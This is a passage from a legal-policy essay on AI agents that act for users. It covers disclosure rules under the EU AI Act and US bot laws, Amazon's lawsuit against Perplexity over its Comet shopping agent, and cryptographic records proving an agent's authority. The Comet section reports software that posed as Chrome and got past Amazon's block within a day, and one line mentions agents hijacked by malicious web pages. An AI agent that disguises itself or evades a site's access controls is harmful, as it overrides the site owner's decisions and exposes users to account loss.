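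More seriously, Article 50(1) supports only part of paragraph 31. The article requires providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, but it doesn't mention the person the system is working for. Conventus Law, commenting on an earlier draft, notes that the word "agent" never appears in the Act, and that the Commission considered adding such concepts through a later amending law but decided against it. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* (2026) also notes that much of the detail about agents appears only in the guidelines.

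A provider whose software wrote, "I'm an AI assistant booking for a client," would thus have a good argument that it had complied with the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 50(1) is meant to let people make informed decisions, and that the caterer can't do so without knowing who is accountable. That is a sensible reason for a legislature to require the client's name, but a less convincing reason to read that requirement into a provision about whether the other party is a machine.

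National authorities enforce Article 50, but the EU's AI Office does so when the same company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. The caterer can complain to an authority, but a fine wouldn't compensate her for turning away another client.

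### The three signatures under each law

The table below compares the main rules, except for Utah's special duties on professionals and the EU's rules on marking and deepfakes.

| Law | Who must disclose, and to whom | Trigger | What to disclose | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | A person using a bot, to people in California | Intent to deceive about both the bot and the content, for a sale or vote | The bot | Court orders and other remedies under the Unfair Competition Law |
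| Maine | A person using a bot in trade, to consumers | A consumer may think the bot is human | That it is not human | Remedies for unfair trade practices |
| New Jersey | A person using a bot, to the person it contacts | Sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate | The bot | Civil penalties |
| Utah | A seller, to consumers | The consumer asks | Generative AI | Administrative fines |
| Federal call rules | The caller, to the person called | An artificial voice | Who is responsible for the call | $500 to $1,500 for a call made without the required consent |
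| EU, with the guidelines | The provider, to any human | Direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | The AI and the person it acts for | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

For Maya's booking, we assume that she has not lied about other quotes and that the caterer is located where each law applies.

| Law | "Maya's AI assistant" | "Maya" | "Alex" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No breach | No breach | No breach |
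| AB 410, if it had passed | No breach | Breach by Maya | Breach by Maya |
| Maine and Utah | No duty to the caterer | No duty to the caterer | No duty to the caterer |
| New Jersey | No breach | Breach if the law covers this booking | Breach if the law covers this booking |
| Federal call rules, if the software phones | Names Maya, but may need consent | Names Maya, but may need consent | Fails to name Maya, and may need consent |
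| EU, if the software sends the email itself | Meets the guidelines | Breach by the provider | Breach by the provider |
| EU, if Maya reviews and sends the email | No label needed | No label needed | No label needed |

None of these laws cancels a contract just because software concealed that it was a bot. They leave that question mostly to ordinary contract law. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce contracts connected with illegal conduct, but doing so here would hurt the caterer, whom the disclosure was meant to inform. Maya probably couldn't avoid the $2,600 bill by arguing that her own software failed to make the disclosure.

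Reed Smith adds that a missing disclosure might be a misleading omission under EU consumer law. That could help a consumer against a business, but not a business against a consumer.

A label could still change the result of a contract dispute, because a court can apply the limits of apparent authority more easily when the caterer can see that Maya isn't the writer. If providers comply with Article 50(1), many emails that would have gone out as "Maya" will go out as "Maya's AI assistant". Users will then find it easier to dispute a promise of $26,000, and recipients will have more reason to check a strange offer before relying on it.

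### What people do when they see the label

There is good evidence that disclosure can put people off. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human staff. Undisclosed chatbots sold about as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot before the conversation cut purchases by almost 80%.

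Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found something similar in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019). People played a repeated game in which each player could gain at the other's expense by not cooperating. Bots that passed as human were better than humans at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when their partners knew they were bots.

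These experiments may overstate what would happen to Maya. They took place before most people had used a capable chatbot, and Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with more experience of AI. The salesbot was also selling something, whereas Maya's software is offering to pay a caterer, who has less reason to turn away a customer than to hang up on a salesperson. The caterer might still answer other inquiries first or ask for a larger deposit.

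Harm to users is not always a reason against disclosure. If bookings by AI agents fall through more often than others, a caterer who asks for a deposit is responding sensibly, and hiding the agent's involvement would make the caterer bear a risk that Maya created. But in Luo and colleagues' study, undisclosed chatbots performed as well as good staff, and the customers who rejected disclosed chatbots thought them less knowledgeable and less empathetic. At least some of that reaction seems to have been prejudice against machines. A legislator who requires disclosure has to accept that it will prompt some sensible caution and some prejudice.

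### The cost of naming the user

Naming the user can also expose them to discrimination. For *Racial Discrimination in the Sharing Economy* (2017), Edelman, Luca and Svirsky sent Airbnb hosts booking requests from invented guests whose profiles were identical except for their names. Hosts were about 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than guests with distinctively white names. An AI agent could ask about dates and prices before naming its user, which would at least make it harder for a host to reject the user at the first message. Paragraph 31 seems to rule out this delay, because Article 50 requires disclosure by the time of the first interaction.

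Disclosing a user's name can also reduce their privacy, even when no one discriminates. Suppose a user asks software to get prices from five addiction clinics or divorce lawyers. A person could phone all five without giving a name, or have a friend call "for someone I know". Software that followed paragraph 31 literally would give the user's name to all five, including the four the user doesn't choose.

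Labels could also burden some disabled users more than others. A person with dyslexia who has software draft an email, checks it and sends it doesn't need a label under the European guidelines. Someone who can't check drafts reliably after a brain injury may have to accept a label on every message, and recipients may take those messages less seriously. A person may also need an artificial voice to speak on the telephone at all. In 2024, the FCC proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities from its restrictions on artificial-voice calls when they use technology to help them communicate. European regulators could similarly distinguish software that conveys a person's own words from software that decides what to say.

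The case for naming the user is strongest just before the parties make a contract. The caterer needs to know whom she can sue before she turns away other work, but not when she first quotes a price. A rule could require software to identify itself as AI in its first message and to name its user before it accepts an offer. That would keep most inquiries private while ending anonymous bookings by "Alex". A host could still refuse a guest at the last moment because of the guest's name, but the host would already have offered a date and a price, so the reason would be easier to prove.

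### Disclosing what the software may agree to

None of the rules in the table requires software to state its authority. The European Commission cites the delegation of authority as one reason for paragraph 31, but a caterer who receives a message that names Maya and discloses that an AI assistant sent it may still not know whether $2,600 is a firm promise.

A duty to disclose the user's full instructions would be too broad. A caterer who can do the job for $1,700 and learns that Maya will pay up to $2,000 has little reason to ask for less than $2,000. Human buyers don't have to reveal their limits, and people would be foolish to negotiate through software that revealed theirs.

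Software can disclose whether it may conclude a deal without disclosing how much it may spend. For example, its signature could state that bookings need Maya's confirmation. If Maya wants the software to close deals, it could write that it can confirm bookings within a budget she has set. The caterer would then know that a limit exists, but she must still rely on the software's claim that $2,600 is within it.

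## Whether the other side can refuse AI agents or demand proof of authority

A caterer who wants to avoid a later dispute over what Maya's software was authorized to promise might refuse to deal with AI agents, or accept them only if they prove their authority before she takes a booking. Amazon has tried refusing them, and its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity led to the first federal appeals court decision on whether an AI agent's use of a customer's account counts as hacking.

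### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A user who is signed in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find a product, compare it with others and order it.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives the company's account of its dispute with Perplexity. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. It agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet software shopping in customers' own accounts and asked Perplexity to make the software identify itself. Perplexity refused, so Amazon put up a technical block. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it.

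Amazon wanted Comet to announce the Assistant in its user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends with each request to identify itself to the website. According to Kaba, Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) notes that the disclosure would also have let Amazon block the Assistant. Perplexity therefore had a commercial reason to refuse.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In its complaint, which Insurance Journal (2025) quotes, Amazon called Comet's visits a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a smaller company to limit its customers' choices.

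On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while the case is pending. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to delete the customer data they had collected there. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures had caused messages to go out on Facebook for its users, and it continued after Facebook blocked it and sent a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit held that this was unauthorized access. Chesney likewise thought that a customer's permission was not enough once Amazon had refused permission.

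The injunction never took effect. Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit paused the injunction within about a week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Who enters the store

At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a Reuters story carried by Stockopedia.

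On 4 August 2026, the panel rejected that view and vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts from the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. "Whoever" means a person, so the Assistant itself can't violate the statute. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

Calling the Assistant a tool didn't decide the case, because someone can use a tool to enter without permission. The judges still had to determine whether it was Perplexity's tool or the user's, so they traced the data. The law firm WSGR describes the steps. The user's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The Assistant then carries them out in the user's browser. Because Perplexity's servers never contact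 Amazon's, the judges concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

This also let them distinguish *Power Ventures*, where the company's own systems had communicated with Facebook. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) adds that *Power Ventures* was mostly about authorization and assumed, without much analysis, that the company was the one gaining access.

Smith also relied on the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in favor of the accused, which applies to the CFAA because it is a criminal statute as well as a basis for lawsuits. Another reason was that Amazon's reading could have exposed ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reasons as the federal one, although California's statute defines access more broadly.

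The result fits the instrument view of software, but the opinion supports that view less than the quotation suggests. The judges were interpreting one word in a hacking statute, and they wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's acts. Someone trying to hold Maya to her software's $2,600 promise could cite the decision to show that a court has treated a user's software as the user's tool, but not as authority on contracts.

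The decision also depends heavily on how Perplexity built Comet. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that AI agents are at greater risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. Many newer agents don't. OpenAI's Chrome extension works in the user's own browser, much as Comet does, but OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote machine, and each of its dots has its own computer. If a dot orders a lamp from a store that has forbidden AI agents, a computer run by the provider contacts the store. The customer would give the Chrome extension the same instruction and may not know that the two products work differently.

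Asking whose computer gained access makes some sense under a law against breaking into computers. Using that question to assign responsibility for AI agents in general would be close to arbitrary, and it would encourage providers to choose a design for legal reasons even if another were safer for customers.

In comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users. He thinks the provider would become the one who acts at some "currently invisible line". He compares the Amazon case with Ticketmaster's successful lawsuit against RMG in 2007. As Goldman understands the unclear facts, RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets and helped them avoid being blocked.

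### What has happened since August

Amazon petitioned the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter, as quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court denied the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

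The lawsuit continues in the trial court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and that Amazon now relies on contract law. The August ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction, so the facts could still change that result too. Evidence that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly would remove the ruling's main support.

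Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords or payment methods. *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

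### Whether a store should be able to refuse

Amazon compares AI agents with food delivery apps, which work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also argues that an AI agent hijacked by a malicious web page can do damage inside a customer's account, and that a store can't watch for this if the software looks like an ordinary browser. Kaba adds that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option, for example because it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery that is already on its way.

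Perplexity answers that an AI agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. Perplexity argues that Amazon is protecting its advertising and upselling from software that ignores both. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, so it benefits if customers can't use a competing one on its site.

Two groups of civil liberties and technology organizations filed briefs for Perplexity. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, that Comet's users, rather than Perplexity, access Amazon's servers. The judges said this brief described the system "most clearly". EFF also worries that large companies use the CFAA against developers who only make tools for visiting websites in new ways.

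The other group's concern was broader than shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). In a statement on the ruling, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, the institute's lawyer Jake Karr called the result a win for the journalists and researchers who study how platforms shape public debate. A website that could make automated access a crime by sending a letter could also use that power against people investigating it. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers also filed briefs.

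Amazon's case for identification is much better than its case about the shopping experience. A customer who uses Comet has chosen to miss Amazon's recommendations, and the judges thought such a customer would blame the Assistant for a bad purchase. But a store has good reasons to want to know that software is operating an account, such as spotting a hijacked agent or interpreting an order for 101 boxes of dog food. Identification currently also makes it easy to ban agents. A rule that required AI agents to identify themselves, and required very large platforms to justify excluding them, would address most of the security concern without letting the platform choose its customers' assistants. A small business, such as a caterer who wants to speak to human customers, shouldn't have to justify excluding agents.

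### Refusing by contract

The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. Businesses already do this. Since 20 February 2026, eBay has prohibited AI agents that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, advise retailers to name automated agents expressly in their terms, get customers' consent conspicuously, and keep records of attempts to get around a block.

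Maya's caterer can do the same without a website. In general, a person who makes an offer can decide who may accept it and how. The caterer's quotation could state, "I take bookings only from people, not from AI assistants." If "Maya's AI assistant" then wrote back to accept, there would be no contract unless the caterer waived that condition. Milder conditions may suit her better. She could let software ask for prices but require the customer to confirm by telephone, or accept a booking from an AI agent only with a deposit.

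Any such condition is hard to enforce if the email is signed "Maya", because the caterer can't tell that software wrote it. The condition still improves the caterer's legal position, because a false impression about who is writing is much more likely to be material if she has just said that it matters to her. If it is material, she could cancel the contract once she finds out. Maya should not be able to use the breach to escape a $2,600 bill, since the condition exists for the caterer's benefit and she can waive it.

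A ban on AI agents can in principle apply to every customer, whereas the theater in *Said v. Butt* singled out a particular one. But the ban may still exclude some people in practice. A customer who can't type or speak easily might be unable to book without software. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable changes to their policies for disabled customers, so a caterer with a blanket ban might have to make an exception.

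### What a breach means for the user

Customers have agreed to Amazon's terms, so a user who uses a forbidden AI agent there may be in breach even if the agent's provider is not. The most likely consequence is that the agent stops working there. A store may also suspend the user's account if its terms allow, and losing the account could matter more to the user than any single purchase. A breach doesn't by itself undo an order that the store has accepted.

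Damages against a shopper are less likely, because the store would have to prove that it lost money. They are more likely against a company that does this on a large scale. Ropes & Gray notes that hiQ, a data company, won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn but later lost under LinkedIn's user agreement because of its scraping and fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

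A provider that never agreed to the store's terms can't breach them, so the store would need another claim. WSGR mentions tortious interference, which includes persuading someone to break a contract, and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with another's property, here the store's servers. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the Ninth Circuit also left open whether Perplexity had authorization, since the court didn't need to decide this after finding that Perplexity had no access.

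Goldman points out that if users are the ones who enter Amazon's computers, Amazon might try to sue them under the hacking statutes. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalize shopping with an AI assistant, so prosecution seems unlikely. But users could easily break a contract without noticing, because someone whose software visits forty shops to find a lamp isn't going to read forty sets of terms. If the software clicks "I agree", attribution probably binds the user to those terms.

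A sensible provider would have its software check for a ban on AI agents and tell the user about it before going further. If the provider instead disguised the software to get past the ban, and the user lost an account as a result, the user would have good reason to blame the provider, though the provider's terms may cap its liability.

### The power of attorney

Refusing all AI agents also turns away customers who would have paid. A caterer who wants the booking but doesn't want to rely on the software alone could ask Maya herself for evidence of its authority.

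A human agent usually proves authority with a power of attorney, a document in which the principal authorizes the agent to act for them. A genuine one contains the principal's own statement, which solves the problem in *Armagas*, where the buyers had only the word of the agent's side that he had special permission. A power of attorney can still mislead, because the signature may be forged or the principal may have changed their mind since signing.

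The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006, a model statute that more than half the US states have adopted, protects people who rely on a power of attorney. Under section 119, someone who accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith may assume that it is genuine and still in force, and that the agent has not exceeded the authority it gives, unless they actually know otherwise.

Suppose Maya gives a human assistant a notarized document that authorizes him to hire a caterer for Saturday, then privately tells him to spend at most $2,000. A caterer who relies on the document in good faith can hold Maya to a $2,600 contract. If the document contains the limit and the caterer has read it, she knows the assistant is exceeding his authority, so she can't rely on section 119.

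Banks often turned away valid powers of attorney because refusing seemed safer than accepting, which left families unable to manage a sick relative's money. Under section 120 of the act, a business can ask for certain further evidence, such as the agent's sworn certification, but it can't delay indefinitely. A court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal costs of the person it refused. The section has exceptions, including one for a business that could also have refused to deal with the principal.

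Maya can't use the act to appoint her software, because the act defines an agent as a person. People also won't visit a notary for a purchase as small as lunch. But the act shows that proof of authority requires both a reliable signature and a rule about who bears the loss when the document is wrong.

### A digital record of authority

A digital version would start with a short record like this one:

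| Item | Maya's record |
|---|---|
| User | Maya, with a means of verifying her identity |
| Software | Her AI agent, with an identifier and its provider's name |
| Task | Hire a caterer for Saturday's party |
| Limit | $2,000 in total, including service charges |
| Expiry | Thursday at 6 p.m. |
| Cancellation | An address where anyone can check whether the record is still valid |

Maya signs the record with a private key, a long secret number stored on her phone. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the software or somebody else changes $2,000 to $2,600, the check fails.

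The software sends the record to the caterer with its offer. The record names a key belonging to the software, and the software proves that it holds that key. Otherwise, anyone who intercepted a copy of the record could pose as Maya's agent. The caterer's booking program then checks both keys, the expiry time and the cancellation page, and compares the proposed deal with the task and the limit. If everything matches, the caterer accepts and keeps a copy in case of a dispute.

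South, Marro and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind the permission screens people see when they connect a mailbox. One token identifies the user, another identifies the AI agent, and a third records what the user has delegated to the agent. The design has the considerable advantage of using technology websites already have.

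South and colleagues also want to translate instructions in ordinary language into permissions that a program can enforce. That is straightforward for "at most $2,000" but much harder for "nothing too fancy". If the translation is wrong, the caterer will see a valid signature on a permission Maya didn't mean to give. She would probably be bound by it, as she would be by a badly drafted letter she had signed.

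Payment companies have concentrated on purchases, where the terms are easier to state. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the user is present, they sign a mandate for a particular basket at a particular price. If they want the software to buy later without them, they first sign a mandate that describes what it may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. The next month, Visa announced a related system that lets merchants verify that Visa has approved a visiting AI agent.

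These are industry protocols that the caterer has no legal duty to use, and they don't come with anything like section 119. A mandate is good evidence of what the user authorized, but ordinary law still determines who bears the loss if a thief signed it or the user had just cancelled it. Card networks could settle this in their own rules for purchases made through them, but Visa's October rules for agent platforms did not.

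The European Union is closer to having a public system for identity. A 2024 regulation gives member states until late December 2026 to offer their residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials and can sign documents. The regulation also lists "powers and mandates" to represent a person or company among the attributes that certificate issuers should be able to check against a public register, where one holds them. That will help to show that someone is a company's director. No register records that Maya wants a caterer, so she would have to sign a record of that herself, and the caterer's software would need to be able to interpret it. The regulation will later require some larger businesses to accept the wallets, but it exempts small ones. Rida's certificate that lets software spend up to €100 is therefore technically plausible, though a wallet alone won't make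 shops recognize it.

### Proving the limit without revealing it

If Maya's record shows the $2,000 limit, the caterer can't reasonably believe that the software is authorized to agree to $2,600. The limit would then protect Maya even if the software made a mistake, while her private instruction might not.

But showing the caterer the record would also reveal Maya's maximum price. If the caterer would have accepted $1,800 but now holds out for $2,000, Maya pays $200 more.

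Whether Maya should show the other side her limit depends on how often the software makes mistakes. If a mistake would cost her $600, showing the limit pays only if the software would otherwise overspend more than a third of the time. At the 0.4% rate in Shimizu and colleagues' test, the protection is worth about $2.40 to her. Negotiation by email is harder than their test, but even at a 10% rate the protection would be worth only $60. For an ordinary purchase, Maya should keep her limit to herself, unless she can prove that a price is within the limit without revealing it.

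The caterer could submit a price to a checking service that answers only yes or no. But if she can ask repeatedly, she can narrow down the limit. She could try $2,600, $2,100, $1,900 and $2,000, and learn that the limit is at least $2,000 and below $2,100. The service should answer only after she has committed to a price, and allow very few attempts.

Cryptographers have a more elegant method, called a range proof. Maya's signed record contains her limit in a sealed form that the caterer can't read. When the two sides agree on $1,900, the software produces a mathematical proof that 1,900 is no greater than the sealed number. It couldn't produce a valid proof for $2,600. The caterer learns that the price is permitted and nothing else about the limit. The software must still provide proofs only for agreed prices, or the caterer could again find the limit by trial and error.

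A simpler method would probably be enough for catering. A program separate from the language model holds the limit and issues a confirmation code for one exact deal, such as "Saturday lunch, $1,900". It has to be separate because a model that could issue its own codes could also issue one for $2,600. The signature on every email would state that bookings are binding only with a code. The caterer would then know that Maya's software has limits and how to check a booking against them, but not what the limits are. If the caterer takes a $2,600 booking without a code, she can't say that Maya led her to think it was authorized.

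The provider might be reluctant to run such a service, because a code issued by mistake would strengthen the caterer's argument that the provider itself had warranted the software's authority. It could limit its liability in the message that carries the code, but if it disclaimed all responsibility, the caterer would have less reason to trust the code.

### How much existing systems already do

Desai and Riedl, who rely on APIs to control much of what an AI agent does, think that much of the third-party problem needs no new proof of authority. An online store accepts an order only in a certain form, from an account it recognizes, with a payment that a bank approves. The store doesn't need to decide whether the buyer has authority, because it has the money before it ships the goods.

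This is convincing for ordinary online shopping. The store sets the price, so the software can't promise too much in a badly worded message, and a return or chargeback can often undo a mistake. It is less reassuring when the program on the other side doesn't cooperate. By Amazon's own account, its block on Comet lasted less than a day, and Amazon has far more engineers than any caterer.

Email has almost none of these controls. An email system delivers a promise of $2,600 the same way it delivers one of $1,900, without requiring payment first. Mail providers check whether a message came from the domain in the sender's address, which helps against forgery, but messages from Maya's software pass because it sends them from her real account. The caterer can't learn from the check whether Maya or the software wrote an email, or what price Maya would accept.

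Phone calls are similar. American phone companies attach a digital signature to many calls to confirm that the caller may use the number shown. If Maya's software called through her own line, the call could pass this check, but the caterer would still know nothing about the software's authority. The caterer would also have less evidence afterwards unless somebody recorded the call.

The caterer can get some of the benefits of an online store by moving the last step of the deal online. Each time someone accepts a quotation, she could reply with a link to a page that shows the menu, the date and the full price of $2,600, and hold the date only after the customer pays a deposit there. She wouldn't have to find out whether she is dealing with software, and the extra step would take honest customers a minute.

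An AI agent could click through that page too, so the payment method matters. If Maya pays through ChatGPT Wallet, she has to approve the payment herself. If the approval screen shows only "deposit, $200", her approval proves only that she agreed to a $200 deposit. If it also shows the remaining $2,400, the caterer has good evidence that she accepted the price herself, and she has a chance to notice that the price is $600 too high.
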